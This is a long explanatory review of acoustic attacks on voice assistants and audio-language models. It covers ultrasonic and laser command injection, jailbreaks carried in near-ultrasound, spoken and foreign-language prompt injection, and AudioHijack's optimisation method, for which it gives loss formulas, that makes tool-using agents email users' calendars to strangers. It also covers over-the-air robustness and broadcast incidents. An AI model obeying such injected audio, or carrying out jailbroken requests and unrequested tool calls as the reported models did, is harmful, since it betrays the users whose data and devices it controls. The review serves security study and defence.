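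The iPhone 6 Plus resisted NUIT completely, and DolphinAttack could only wake it from 2 centimetres away. Xia and colleagues found that its amplifier stayed linear up to 115 decibels, while the iPhone X's began to deviate at 73. But the older phone stayed linear by amplifying less, which also made it worse at detecting quiet speech. When the researchers played "Hey Siri" at the level of a soft voice from 50 centimetres, it woke 10% of the time, while the iPhone X woke every time. Apple's later phones amplify more, which makes them better at detecting quiet speech but also more vulnerable to ultrasonic attacks.

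### Long prompts in near-ultrasound

A short command such as "Open the door" can still be recognized after a lot of distortion. A long, carefully worded prompt to a language model tolerates less, and early ultrasonic attacks garbled speech too much to deliver one reliably. In Sirens' Whisper, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Ling and colleagues first measured how loudspeakers, rooms and microphones altered each frequency. They then averaged the results and shaped the signal so that the distortion would largely cancel out. The signal occupies 17 to 22 kilohertz and plays through an ordinary loudspeaker.

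The tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. In the standard set-up, a HiVi loudspeaker played the signal to an iPhone 14 Pro 1 metre away in a quiet room. GLM-4-Air complied with 94% of the 50 harmful requests and Grok-4 with 78%. Two audio-language models also received the prompts. GLM-4-Voice complied with 98% and Qwen-Omni-Turbo with 58%.

Those scores depend partly on how easily each model can be manipulated, so they are a poor measure of the ultrasonic channel. Comparing one model's scores under different conditions is more useful. Grok-4's score fell from 78% at 1 metre to 76% at 4 metres, and to 70% when the sound came from the side. It was 68% with a Redmi Note 12 as the recorder and 78% with a separate Hikvision microphone. Background noise at 50 or 60 decibels, including recorded restaurant chatter, made little difference.

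The result for distance is surprisingly good. If the strength of the recorded command is proportional to the square of the sound pressure, the command should be about 16 times weaker at 4 metres than at 1 metre in open air. Echoes in a room would reduce the loss and recognisers can handle quiet speech, but the measurement is worth repeating in another laboratory.

The main tests also did not require the sound to wake an assistant, as a real attack might have to. For the text-only models, the researchers recorded the sound on a phone or microphone, had an Alibaba cloud service transcribe it and gave the transcript to the model. This is good evidence that a long prompt can still be recognised after passing through the air and the microphone, but weaker evidence that an assistant waiting for its wake word would act on it.

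In a small but careful listening test, 32 people sat about 1 metre from a loudspeaker and heard two labelled samples, one with the hidden signal and one without. They then had to say which of the two matched a third. They were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, depending on the background sound, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The participants were aged 21 to 63, so the test did not show whether children or teenagers, who may have better hearing, would notice the signal.

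Ling and colleagues also looked at a defence that Xia and colleagues had proposed. If speech in a recording came from ultrasound, squaring the high-frequency part of the recording should reproduce that speech, so software can check whether the two match. In Xia and colleagues' test on an iPhone XR, this separated 200 attacks from 100 genuine wake words without error. But the check requires a recording that still contains the high frequencies. Of the three recorders in the 2026 study, the Redmi phone kept them, while the iPhone 14 Pro and the Hikvision microphone filtered them out. The check would not work on the audio that Siri analyses either, because that audio stops at 8 kilohertz.

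### When the signal is light

A microphone can pick up a command even when nobody plays any sound. Sugawara and colleagues aimed a laser at the small opening above a device's microphone and varied the laser's brightness in step with a spoken command. The microphone produced a matching voltage, as if someone had spoken the command.

To find out why, the researchers opened a microphone and shone light on each part separately. The strongest signal came from the chip that converts the movement of the diaphragm (the thin membrane that sound pushes back and forth) into a voltage. Light striking the chip creates a small current, which the circuit processes as part of the sound. When they covered the chip with opaque resin, that signal disappeared, but light on the diaphragm still produced a signal, probably by making it vibrate.

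All 17 devices the researchers tested responded. With a 5-milliwatt laser, the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States, they controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from the far end of a 110-metre corridor. They counted a distance as successful only if the device recognised four different commands three times in a row. Phones were harder to control. Even at 60 milliwatts, the range was 10 metres for an iPhone XR and 5 metres for a Galaxy S9. In a more realistic trial, they aimed from a bell tower and got a command through a closed double-glazed window to a Google Home on a fourth-floor windowsill 75 metres away.

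This attack needs a clear line of sight and precise aim, and a person in the room might notice a bright spot on the speaker or see its lights come on. Moving the device away from the window would usually stop the attack. It matters mainly because it defeats the common assumption that anyone giving a smart speaker orders must be close enough to be heard. The devices obeyed even though the laser hit only one of their several microphones, while a voice in the room would have reached them all.

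### Sounds too low to hear

Very low sounds can also be inaudible, and recording them doesn't depend on a flaw in the microphone's electronics. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (August 2026) describes adding intermittent low-frequency waves to the input of six audio-language models. Accuracy on audio-understanding tasks fell by as much as 67 percentage points. People barely noticed the waves, giving the altered audio an average audibility rating of 1.33, compared with 1.17 for clean audio. The attack is black-box and uses one general template for the wave.

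These waves carry no words, and the reported harm is that models misunderstand their input. An attacker could use them to make a device miss a request or misreport a recording. That is less alarming than unlocking a door, but it could matter if someone relies on the answer. Small loudspeakers reproduce very low notes poorly, so an attack that works on a file may be hard to play from a phone or laptop. The researchers' defence looks for an unusual pattern of low frequencies and, if it finds one, prompts the user for a second recording. When the second recording was clean, average accuracy rose from 28.5% under attack to 46.1%. An attacker who is still in the room could spoil the second recording too.

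## What changes when the listener is a language model with tools?

An attacker who fools a speech recogniser puts a wrong sentence in its transcript. On an early voice assistant, that sentence did harm only if it matched a command the assistant knew, such as opening a door. A language model with tools accepts almost any wording, and it can use the result of one action in the next, for example by reading a calendar and then emailing what it finds.

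A cascade, which passes a transcript to a language model, has this problem too. *You Are the Trigger* describes a tampered speech model that added a bank-transfer instruction to one person's transcripts. Four tool-using agents then made the transfers in a test environment. An attacker who can only supply sound would have to get the same effect from a recording, and research on such attacks mainly concerns audio-language models.

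### Instructions anyone can hear

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues were the first to demonstrate prompt injection through sound, in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023). They attacked PandaGPT, an open chatbot that accepts sound and images as well as text. Simply adding a spoken instruction to a recording did not work. PandaGPT compresses a whole clip into one vector, the same size as its language model uses for a single token (a word or piece of a word). That probably leaves little room for the wording of a sentence.

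Bagdasaryan and colleagues used gradient descent to alter a recording until the chatbot began its answer with text of their choice. In one example, a user asks the chatbot to describe a sound and gets a phishing message. In another, the researchers planted an instruction to mention Italy, and the chatbot's first answer contained a promise to follow it. This affected later answers too, because a chatbot receives the conversation so far with each new question. The promise was therefore part of the input each time, as if the chatbot had already agreed to it. The researchers call this dialog poisoning.

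This was a proof of concept. The attackers needed the model's weights, put no limit on how much they changed the sound, and reported examples instead of success rates. The user could also read the planted promise in the first answer. But the work showed that a chatbot with no connection to the outside world can still be attacked, because its user may give it a hostile recording, perhaps from an email or a WhatsApp voice message.

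Developers have since trained many models to follow speech, and the method that failed on PandaGPT now works on some of them. Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, tested five models by adding sounds or synthetic speech to a user's recording, with no attempt to hide them. They tried four kinds of interference:

- A background sound. Asked where a conversation was taking place, a model answered "office", but after the researchers added a toilet flush it answered "bathroom".
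- A planted question. The user typed a question about the limitations of some software, and a voice in the recording asked about its strengths. The model described the strengths.
- Planted context. A voice remarked that people often assume women lack aptitude for engineering. A model that had said it could not judge whether the speaker was a competent engineer now said she was not.
- A planted standard. A model scoring emotions gave a fearful voice 1 out of 5. It gave the same voice 5 after the recording stated that this voice was the benchmark for a 5.

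The table shows how often each model ignored the first two kinds when it had no special warning in its system prompt.

| Model | Ignored the planted question | Ignored the background sound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 3% | 26% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% | 10% |
| SALMONN | 48% | 64% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 92% | 32% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 94% | 19% |

GPT-4o-audio's 3% is less alarming than it looks because the planted questions were harmless and concerned the same material as the typed ones. A model trained to answer spoken questions could reasonably take one for part of the request. The test shows that some models barely separate the user's request from the material that comes with it, but the models had no tools, so it doesn't show whether they would send an email on a stranger's orders.

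Hou and colleagues also found that models that followed instructions better tended to be easier to mislead, while those with stronger safety training resisted more. This makes sense because the attack is itself an instruction, but five models are too few to establish a trend. Delivery also mattered. SALMONN ignored the planted question three times as often when the voice spoke at 1.4 times normal speed as at 0.6 times.

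### A reply that the attacker chose

Someone playing a recording may notice a spoken instruction in it, and a model like Phi-4-multimodal will usually ignore the instruction. AudioHijack, an attack that Chen and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, avoids both problems because its recordings contain no spoken instruction.

Suppose a user asks an assistant that can use their calendar and email to summarize a podcast episode. An attacker altered the episode before the user downloaded it, and it now sounds like the same conversation in a slightly echoing room.

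The model converts the episode and the request into vectors and writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next token is, given the audio, the request and the reply so far. With a clean episode, the reply would probably start with a phrase like "This episode covers". The altered audio changes the probabilities to make a different opening the most likely. In one opening that Chen and colleagues tested, the model agrees to list the calendar entries for the next three days and send them to an outside email address, then writes the character that starts a tool call.

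The model then continues from this opening as it would from any other text. The most likely continuation is a request to the calendar and, when the entries come back, a request to the email tool. The surrounding software receives two valid tool calls and runs them, emailing the user's calendar entries to a stranger when the user only wanted a summary.

The attacker only has to control the opening of the reply, because the model can complete the rest with its ordinary skill at using tools. Dialog poisoning works on the same principle, but here the planted sentence takes effect within a single reply. The attack can therefore also work on models that do not follow spoken instructions. If a developer checked the episode by transcribing it with a separate recogniser, the transcript would probably contain only the podcast.

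To find the altered audio, the attacker runs a search much like Carlini and Wagner's, except that the target is the model's reply instead of a transcript. If x is the altered audio, q is the user's request and r is the chosen opening, made up of tokens r₁ to rₙ, the loss is

ℓ(x, q, r) = − Σ log p(rᵢ | x, q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all n tokens.

### Making it work on different models and requests

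This search fails at the start for some audio-language models, which replace each slice of sound with the nearest entry in a fixed list of codes, called audio tokens, before the language model receives it. A slight change to the sound usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the loss does not change and the attacker has no gradient to follow. Chen and colleagues run the model forwards with the real codes, but compute the gradient as if each code were a weighted blend of every entry in the list. The blend changes smoothly with the sound, so an attacker can use the gradient to find which way to push the sound to reach a more useful code.

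A harder problem is that the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. One person may want a summary of the podcast, another a transcript or the guest's name. When the researchers tuned a recording to a single request, it worked on only 18–65% of other requests to Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from the French company Mistral. Tuning each recording to many requests at once raised the success rate above 77% on requests not used in the tuning.

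They also examined the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In failed attacks, weight shifted from the audio to the user's request. The researchers added a penalty to the search whenever the audio's share of attention fell below a set level. This raised the success rate by 11–33 percentage points for recordings tuned to one request but by only 1–14 points for those tuned to many, so the variety of requests seems to account for most of the latter's success.

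The disguise is the imitated echo that an overlapping team had developed for *AdvReverb*. Putting everything together, the attacker minimises

(average of ℓ over many requests) + α · (distance from a naturally echoing copy) + β · (shortfall in attention)

where α and β set how much weight the search gives to stealth and to attention.

### How often it worked

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from companies including Alibaba, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. They tried to make the models misbehave in six ways: claiming the audio was empty or that the model could not hear it, refusing to help, making a false claim (such as that ice cream improves memory), giving the user a phishing link, adopting a persona such as a pirate, and misusing tools. Each altered recording lasted 15 seconds. The researchers tuned it on 100 requests and tested it on 100 others,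 some typed and some spoken.

The average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%. Except for tool misuse, the averages come from 130 pairings of a model with a chosen reply, each tested on 100 requests, for a total of 13,000 trials. This is strong evidence that an altered recording keeps working when the request changes, but weaker evidence about how many recordings an attacker could alter successfully.

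SpeechGPT was much harder to attack than the other models, misbehaving as the attacker intended in only 15–42% of trials, depending on the behaviour. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its list of 1,000 audio tokens, which gives the attacker's search few ways to steer the reply. The attack worked well on GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, which also rely on audio tokens but have lists of more than 16,300. A shorter list is unlikely to be a good defence, though, because it probably discards detail that a model needs to understand ordinary sound.

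Controlling the opening of a reply doesn't guarantee control of what follows. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes stated the planted falsehood and then corrected it.

Three of the models could use tools: Ultravox-v5, Phi-4-multimodal and Voxtral-Mini. The researchers gave them tools to search the web, download a file, list calendar entries and send email. The table shows how often each model carried out the attacker's task when the planted opening was a sentence.

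| Attacker's task | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a chosen web search | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Download a file from a chosen address | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| List the calendar, then email it out | 95% | 83% | 59% |

For the single-step tasks, the researchers also tried planting the tool call instead of a sentence. This usually worked better and raised the rate for downloads to 100%, 83% and 95%. It may also be harder to notice, since software normally runs a tool call without reading it aloud.

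Phi-4-multimodal's results are striking because it ignored 94% of the planted questions in Hou and colleagues' test. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast suggests that being able to ignore a second voice in a recording does little to protect a model against a recording in which nobody gives an instruction.

Voxtral-Mini's 59% is the lowest figure for tool misuse by a wide margin. Each score is the product of three rates: how often the model made the tool calls, how often it wrote them correctly, and how often they ran with the right details. For Voxtral-Mini these were 63%, 97% and 96%, so nearly all the failures came from not making the calls. The model often stopped to ask the user for confirmation before sending the email. Nothing outside the model enforced this step, and it still emailed the calendar in more than half of the trials.

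The podcast example would be harder than most of these tests because a podcast is long. Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of longer recordings to try to make Gemma-3n, a small Google model, claim that the audio was empty. The attack succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute clip and 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%. Their hardware could not handle anything longer, so it is unknown how well the attack would work on an hour-long episode. An attacker who controls the whole file could alter more of it, but preparing a ten-minute clip already took nearly two hours on two graphics cards.

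### Agents hosted by Microsoft and Mistral

Customers usually reach a company's models over the internet, so Chen and colleagues also sent recordings made using local copies to three hosted models: Phi-4-multimodal on Microsoft's Azure service, and Voxtral-Mini and the larger Voxtral-Small from Mistral. They supplied the same tools as before but did not know exactly how each service described them to its model.

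The recordings caused tool misuse in 58% of trials on Phi-4-multimodal, 65% on Voxtral-Mini and 41% on Voxtral-Small. These rates are somewhat inflated, because for each kind of misbehaviour the team used 50 trials that had already succeeded on the local model. Phi-4-multimodal misused tools in about 85% of the local trials. If the trials that failed locally would also have failed on Azure, its overall rate on Azure would be nearer 50% than 58%. That is still very high for an attacker who can send the same file to thousands of people.

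The first two tests also provide little evidence about whether the attack transfers between different models, because the attackers had practised on open versions of the hosted models. Voxtral-Small is a better test. It has a different language model from Voxtral-Mini, with 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, though both use the same component to convert sound into vectors. The recordings still worked fairly often, except when the reply had to contain a phishing link. Those attacks succeeded only 14% of the time, probably because a web address is useless unless every character is right.

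Chen and colleagues concede that their recordings do not yet transfer well between models, especially those from different families. They did not report results for OpenAI's GPT models or Gemini, whose weights are not public. A company that builds its assistant on an open model, or publishes a close relative of its commercial one, is much more exposed to this attack than a company that keeps its whole family of models private.

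The experiments also did not test a finished product. The researchers gave the models audio as data, so the sound did not have to cross a room or wake a device. The agents were simple and had none of the permissions, screens and third-party apps of a phone or smart speaker, which might block the attack or give an attacker more to exploit.

### Would the user notice?

The evidence that people would not notice AudioHijack is weaker than the evidence that it works. Chen and colleagues used signal measures, such as a signal-to-noise ratio of 28.6 to 30 decibels, and no human listeners. They calculated that ratio by comparing the altered audio with a copy of the original to which they had added a natural echo, so it leaves out the echo itself, which may be the easiest part to hear.

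*AdvReverb* offers the best available evidence on whether people would notice an attack. In its listening test, people did better than chance at spotting the imitated echo but still made many mistakes. A user who asks for a summary may never play the recording.

However, the user might well notice the reply. Someone who asks for a summary and hears the assistant agree to email their calendar will know something is wrong, although the email may already have been sent. If the attacker makes the reply open with a tool call instead, the user won't hear the assistant agree, but may still wonder what happened to the summary.

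### Speaking over the user

A different attack needs no access to the model's weights and takes place while the user is talking. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, mixed a planted instruction into a user's spoken request. They made the instruction loud and short enough for the model to recognize despite the overlap, and worded it like a system notice that the task had changed.

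Liu and colleagues tested ten ways of disguising the instruction on 11 models, with simulated tools for jobs such as managing a smart home or making payments. On average, the models followed the attacker's instruction 49% of the time. A preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 27%. Another language model helped judge the outcomes. The researchers warn that a simulated tool call does not prove that a real product would carry out the same action.

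Instructions disguised by whispering succeeded 6% of the time, while those disguised by using a foreign language succeeded 72% of the time, and more than 90% with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The foreign-language attack requires only that the model can follow instructions in a language its user doesn't understand, which is now true of almost any assistant. The attacker doesn't need signal processing to make the instructions hard for a person to hear.

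Instructions carried by ultrasound had the highest average, 82%. This figure is somewhat uncertain because the result for prepared files depends on how well the team imitated a real microphone's distortion.

Liu and colleagues suggest that better models may be easier to attack, because a model that can pick out faint speech beneath a loud voice can also pick out the attacker's speech. Gemini 3 Pro fits this pattern. It completed 93% of ordinary requests when there was no attack, compared with 42% for Flash-Lite, whose apparent resistance to attack may only reflect how often it fails at tasks in general. But Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed 94% of ordinary requests and followed the attacker only 45% of the time, so a capable model does not have to be as easy to hijack as Gemini 3 Pro was.

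The attack also tends to interfere with the user's own request. Across the 11 models, the share of requests completed correctly fell from 76% to 25%. Someone who asks for the weather and gets no forecast may suspect a fault, but they would probably think of a speech recognition error before an attack.

Unlike the AudioHijack team, Liu and colleagues tested a real product with people present. Twenty volunteers from their laboratory asked a Doubao AI Smartphone, a Chinese phone with an assistant that can operate its apps, to check the weather and plan a route. Meanwhile, the researchers injected commands without telling the volunteers when or how. When they used ultrasound, the phone carried out the injected commands about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed anything. Volunteers often noticed a voice when the researchers used speech in a dialect, but they did not understand the commands.

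In one demonstration, the phone turned on live location sharing in a map app and texted the link to the attacker. The equipment included a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, which would be hard to hide in a café. But the attacker did not need the phone's wake word, because the user had already started the conversation.

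## Do these attacks work across a room, and has anyone used them?

AudioHijack fed its recordings to the models as files, as did most other adversarial audio attacks with success rates near 100%. An attacker with only a loudspeaker needs the attack to still work after the sound has passed through the air, someone else's microphone and the device's own processing, any of which can alter the recording more than the attacker did.

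### What a room does to a recording

Every loudspeaker plays some frequencies too loudly and others too softly, and microphones distort sound in a similar way. Abdullah and colleagues point out that early hidden commands often worked only with particular microphones and loudspeakers.

The room then adds echoes. If a reflection off a table travels 17 centimetres farther than the direct sound, a 1,000-hertz tone arrives half a cycle late and partly cancels the direct sound, while a 2,000-hertz tone arrives a full cycle late and reinforces it. Moving the phone a few centimetres changes which frequencies get stronger. Ordinary speech stays easy to recognize because it spreads its information over many frequencies, but an adversarial change may depend on the details that the echoes distort.

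Background noise can also mask the change. Chen and colleagues played their *Devil's Whisper* songs at about 65 to 75 decibels in a room with about 50 decibels of noise. If a song plays at 70 decibels and the hidden change is 30 decibels weaker, the change arrives at 40 decibels, about 10 decibels below the noise. In open air, doubling the distance weakens the change by another 6 decibels, while the noise stays the same. Attackers who use loudspeakers therefore make much larger changes. In the songs that Chen and colleagues played to commercial assistants, the change was on average only about 9 to 12 decibels weaker than the music.

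The device may then suppress noise and compress the sound before a model receives it. This can ruin an attack, but an attacker can also target the processing. Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, used hidden noise to make four recent noise-suppression models output gibberish, even in simulated playback through the air. They failed to make the models output chosen speech or to transfer an attack between models, so blocking a spoken request this way seems much easier than forging one.

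Attackers prepare for the room by simulating it. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner's search, where x is the original recording, d the change and t the target phrase, the attacker now minimises

ℓ(h₁ ∗ (x + d) + n₁, t) + … + ℓ(h_N ∗ (x + d) + n_N, t)

Here each h is the echo pattern of one simulated room, which the attacker applies by convolution (∗), and each n is random noise. A change that lowers this sum has to work reasonably well in many rooms, so it cannot depend on one room's echoes. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* describes a search that used more than 700 simulated rooms at every step, each with a block to represent a sofa and one cloth-covered wall to represent a curtain.

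Results in real rooms have been mixed. *Imperio* (2019) tested recordings in a lecture room of about 77 square metres, a meeting room and an office, and found that one version of a recording could work in all three. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), recordings usually worked in simulated rooms, but in a real office most settings never produced the exact target phrase, so simulation is a poor substitute for testing with a real loudspeaker. Simulating rooms more like the real one raised the best success rate to 8.4%, and about half of those successes came from two of the 50 recordings, which worked every time.

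### A Chromebook, an iPhone and Qwen2-Audio

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, ran such a test on Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model. Using the model's weights, they searched for short bursts of noise that would make it output "Hey Qwen", either alone or followed by a request to delete calendar events or to send money. When they fed the noise in as a file, the model wrote the target phrase every time.

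For the test through the air, they played four seconds of noise from an HP Chromebook, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. Noise that they had prepared without simulating any distortion never worked. They then added up to three kinds of distortion to the search:

- shifting the sound in time, since an attacker doesn't know when the phone will start recording
- adding random noise
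- deleting random bands of frequencies, so that the attack could not depend on a band that the equipment might weaken.

| Distortion used in the search | Success through the air |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and added noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and deleted frequencies | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Deleting frequencies evidently mattered most, which fits the idea that loudspeakers, rooms and microphones distort a sound mainly by weakening some of its frequencies. Fairly generic distortions were enough for the attack to work without a model of the room.

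The 100% means that the model produced the phrase with each of ten random seeds, which set the chance element in its replies. It doesn't show whether the attack would work in other rooms, with other phones or at other distances. The paper doesn't give the size of the room or the distance between the laptop and the phone.

Success also meant only that the model wrote certain words. Qwen2-Audio had no calendar or bank account to control, and Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that their test had no real wake-word detector or password check on payments. A phone with a separate detector for "Hey Siri" would not wake just because a language model that runs after the detector could be made to write those words. The experiment shows that adversarial noise for an audio-language model can survive a cheap loudspeaker and an ordinary phone's microphone, but it does not estimate how often a stranger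 could use that noise to delete someone's calendar events.

Telling the model to ignore background noise did not help. With that instruction in its system prompt, it still wrote "Hey Qwen" every time.

The researchers also tried an easier attack, which was to disrupt a user's request. They played noise from the Chromebook alongside 25 clips of people reading aloud, and measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to its own output. Perplexity averaged about 14 with adversarial noise, 3 with random noise of similar strength and 1 with no added noise. In one case, a sentence about an old man's grief for two friends became a remark about dating and older women. An attacker could use this method to make an assistant useless in a particular place. A loud radio might have the same effect.

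### Playing to commercial devices

CommanderSong, the attack that hid commands in music, already had high success rates through the air in 2018. Yuan and colleagues played altered songs in a 16-by-8-metre meeting room, recorded them from 1.5 metres away on an iPhone 6S and gave the recordings to Kaldi. For one command, changing only the loudspeaker lowered the success rate from 96% with a JBL portable speaker to 70% with a broadcast loudspeaker and 60% with a laptop.

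About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in these louder versions, but 40% blamed the loudspeaker or something like radio interference, and none made out a word of the command.

The attackers had Kaldi's weights. Chen and colleagues later tested CommanderSong recordings of eight commands on Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft's Cortana and an Amazon Echo. They played each recording ten times, from 5 to 15 centimetres away, and none of the 80 plays triggered its command. *Devil's Whisper*, which they designed for products whose weights they did not have, did much better in the same test.

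| What the researchers played | Times the device obeyed, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| A plain synthetic voice | 80 |
| *Devil's Whisper* | 46 |
| A song with an ordinary voice mixed in equally faintly | 9 |
| CommanderSong | 0 |

The paper's headline figure of 98% is the share of 50 commands for which the researchers could make at least one recording that worked twice in up to 30 plays. Ten of those commands were tested on an IBM transcription service that received phone recordings, not on a finished assistant. A homeowner would care more about the 46 in 80, or 58%, and about the distance. The farthest success that Chen and colleagues mention is turning off a light through an Echo from 2 metres away. A command to Cortana worked from 50 centimetres.

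Seven of the recordings controlled Siri in January 2019 but stopped working that July. Chen and colleagues suspected that Apple had changed Siri to ignore speech with music behind it, because an ordinary voice mixed into a song also failed in seven of eight tries. A routine update can disable a whole collection of recordings, perhaps without the defender knowing it, so an attacker has to keep testing against the current version of a product.

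Newer attacks may have overcome some of these limits. Xu and colleagues' music-matching method succeeded in every reported loudspeaker test on Gemini, Alexa and Doubao, but it relies on people ignoring an audible change, which they are more likely to do in a café than in a quiet bedroom.

Liu and colleagues measured how a loudspeaker's position affects attacks on audio-language models that mix injected instructions with a user's speech. With the loudspeaker half a metre away and pointing at the device, the average success rate was 69%. It fell to 28% when they moved the loudspeaker 90 degrees to the side, although some attacks still worked about half the time on some models. The loudspeaker played the user's words and the injected command as one mixture, so the test didn't reproduce a user and an attacker in different parts of a room.

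Inaudible commands weakened fastest with distance, while foreign-language speech carried much farther. In a small trial of three models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, the foreign-language attack worked in 10 of 12 cases. It doesn't depend on a delicate signal, so it carries across a room about as well as any other speech.

Liu and colleagues analysed 22,000 model runs and found that the attack worked as well or better when it overlapped more of the user's speech, so its timing mattered less than one might expect. But when the attack covered more than three-quarters of the user's request, the models often completed that request less than 20% of the time.

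### Measuring stealth and success in the same place

An attack can seem both quiet and effective if researchers measure its loudness in one place and its success in another. The usual signal-to-noise ratio compares the original recording with the change before playback. In a room, a person on the sofa and a phone on the table receive different mixtures of the two, and furniture or a corner may favour one position over the other. The ratio calculated from the file therefore doesn't exactly describe what either the person or the phone receives.

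Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) argue in *Room for Error* that researchers have ignored too much of the effect of room acoustics because physical tests are slow. They propose two ratios, one for how well an attack is concealed at its source and one for how effectively it reaches the victim's device. They also built a fast acoustic simulator and used it to run over 8 million evaluations of attacks on Whisper and wav2vec, two widely used families of speech recogniser. Taking the acoustics into account raised the recognisers' word error rate by as much as 94.5% in relative terms, which would turn an error rate of 10%, for example, into about 19%.

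Tests that ignore the room may therefore exaggerate how well an attack travels, but they may also underestimate an attacker who plans for the room. The 94.5% is a best case for the attacker, and it counts wrong words, which are easier to cause than one particular command. Attacks that succeeded in simulation failed in the real office in 2023, which is also a reason to check a sample of these 8 million cases with actual loudspeakers.

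### The Echo that obeyed itself

Distance hardly matters if the loudspeaker and microphone are in the same device. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) found that an Amazon Echo would carry out commands it had played itself. An attacker could send the commands over Bluetooth or through a radio station the Echo was streaming.

The Bluetooth route required someone to be near the speaker once, for about 25 seconds, to pair a phone with it, which took no PIN. The attacker could then disconnect and reconnect days later from within Bluetooth range. Schneier (2022), in *Hacking Alexa through Alexa's Speech*, stressed this need for initial access, which limits the attack mainly to guests, neighbours and others who can get close. The radio route worked remotely and could reach many homes, but the attacker first had to persuade each owner to start the station.

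An Echo lowers its volume when it detects the wake word, so it often missed the rest of a command that it was playing itself. Esposito and colleagues found that if the Bluetooth audio included "Echo, turn off", the speaker stopped lowering its volume for the rest of the stream. This roughly doubled the recognition rate. With the flaws combined, the Echo carried out 99% of the commands correctly. The researchers could control home appliances, buy things from Amazon and change linked calendars.

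They could also leave a malicious Alexa app, called a skill, running in the background to intercept what the owner said next. A skill normally closes if the user says nothing for eight seconds, but theirs stayed open for over an hour by replying with a long chain of pauses. It could answer in Alexa's place or ask for a PIN, so an owner could be tricked into revealing the PIN that protects a door lock.

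The commands were ordinary synthetic speech. Esposito and colleagues also tried adversarial audio, but its success rate was too low for a real attack. Although the spoken commands were audible, the attack went undetected and kept working in most cases when tested in three volunteers' homes, presumably because people are not always in the room with their speaker.

Amazon rated the flaws as medium severity and later released patches that blocked the radio route in the form the researchers had shown. The Bluetooth route still worked after those patches. This case is unusual because the Echo could have identified the source of the sound by comparing the command with its exact copy of the audio it was playing. The attack succeeded because of ordinary software decisions, and a better speech recogniser would not have prevented it.

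### Are models the same as products?

When IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported on AudioHijack in May 2026, Microsoft replied that the researchers had tested models, not finished applications. Futurism's *The Quiet Place* described the attack as effective against mainstream products from Microsoft and Mistral. This overstates the evidence, because the researchers used their own agents.

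Microsoft is right to make this distinction, because a finished application might refuse to email a new address or ask the user to tap a button first. But a company that sells access to a model leaves much of the work of adding such safeguards to its customers, and some of them will do it badly. Microsoft's reply also leaves out attacks that researchers have carried out on finished products, such as the injected commands that a Doubao phone followed about 60% of the time.

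In the same report, Eugene Bagdasarian, who led the attack on PandaGPT, pointed out that many services compress audio on its way to a model, which can remove the fine detail an attack depends on. When Sadasivan and colleagues passed their iPhone recording through a neural audio compressor, the attack failed at every setting.

However, they had not prepared the attack for that compressor. A CommanderSong clip still worked after the researchers put it on YouTube, which compresses uploads, and played it to a phone half a metre away. By 2022, other researchers had fooled Google's recogniser through video-call software nearly every time. Compression is an obstacle for attackers who have not planned for it, but those who know which service the victim uses can include its compression in the search, along with the simulated rooms.

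### Broadcasts, accidents and beacons

Ordinary speech on television has already set off devices in many homes at once. In January 2017, a presenter on the San Diego station CW6 was discussing a child who had ordered a dollhouse through an Echo, and repeated something like the child's request. Viewers told the station that their own Echos had then tried to order dollhouses.

Three months later, Burger King did it on purpose. An actor in a 15-second television advert asked Google's assistant what a Whopper was, and viewers' Google Home speakers began reading out the Wikipedia article on the burger. Within hours, Google stopped its speakers from responding to the advert. Burger King then aired a slightly different version that set them off again.

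The advert was a stunt, and at worst it made devices read out unwanted information about hamburgers. But it deliberately used unverified sound to trigger devices without their owners' consent, and it worked on a national scale with a clear human voice. The quick response also shows a weakness of broadcast attacks. Thousands of people heard the advert set off a device, so Google knew exactly which recording to block.

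Accidental activations are much more common. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television to smart speakers from Google, Apple, Amazon and Harman Kardon, and excluded every case in which a character said the wake word. The worst devices woke about 0.4 times an hour, or about 11 times a week in a household that watches four hours of television a day. A Google Home Mini woke 0.95 times an hour during *The West Wing*, a political drama with dense dialogue.

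The researchers ran their tests up to 12 times, and most of these false activations appeared in fewer than a quarter of the runs. But about 21% of the Google speaker's activations, and 18% of those on Apple's HomePod, appeared in more than three-quarters of them. Dubois and colleagues warn that someone making an advert or a YouTube video could use phrases that nearly match a wake word to wake speakers without an obvious one. Even a phrase that works one time in ten would wake about 100,000 speakers if it played in a million homes with a speaker.

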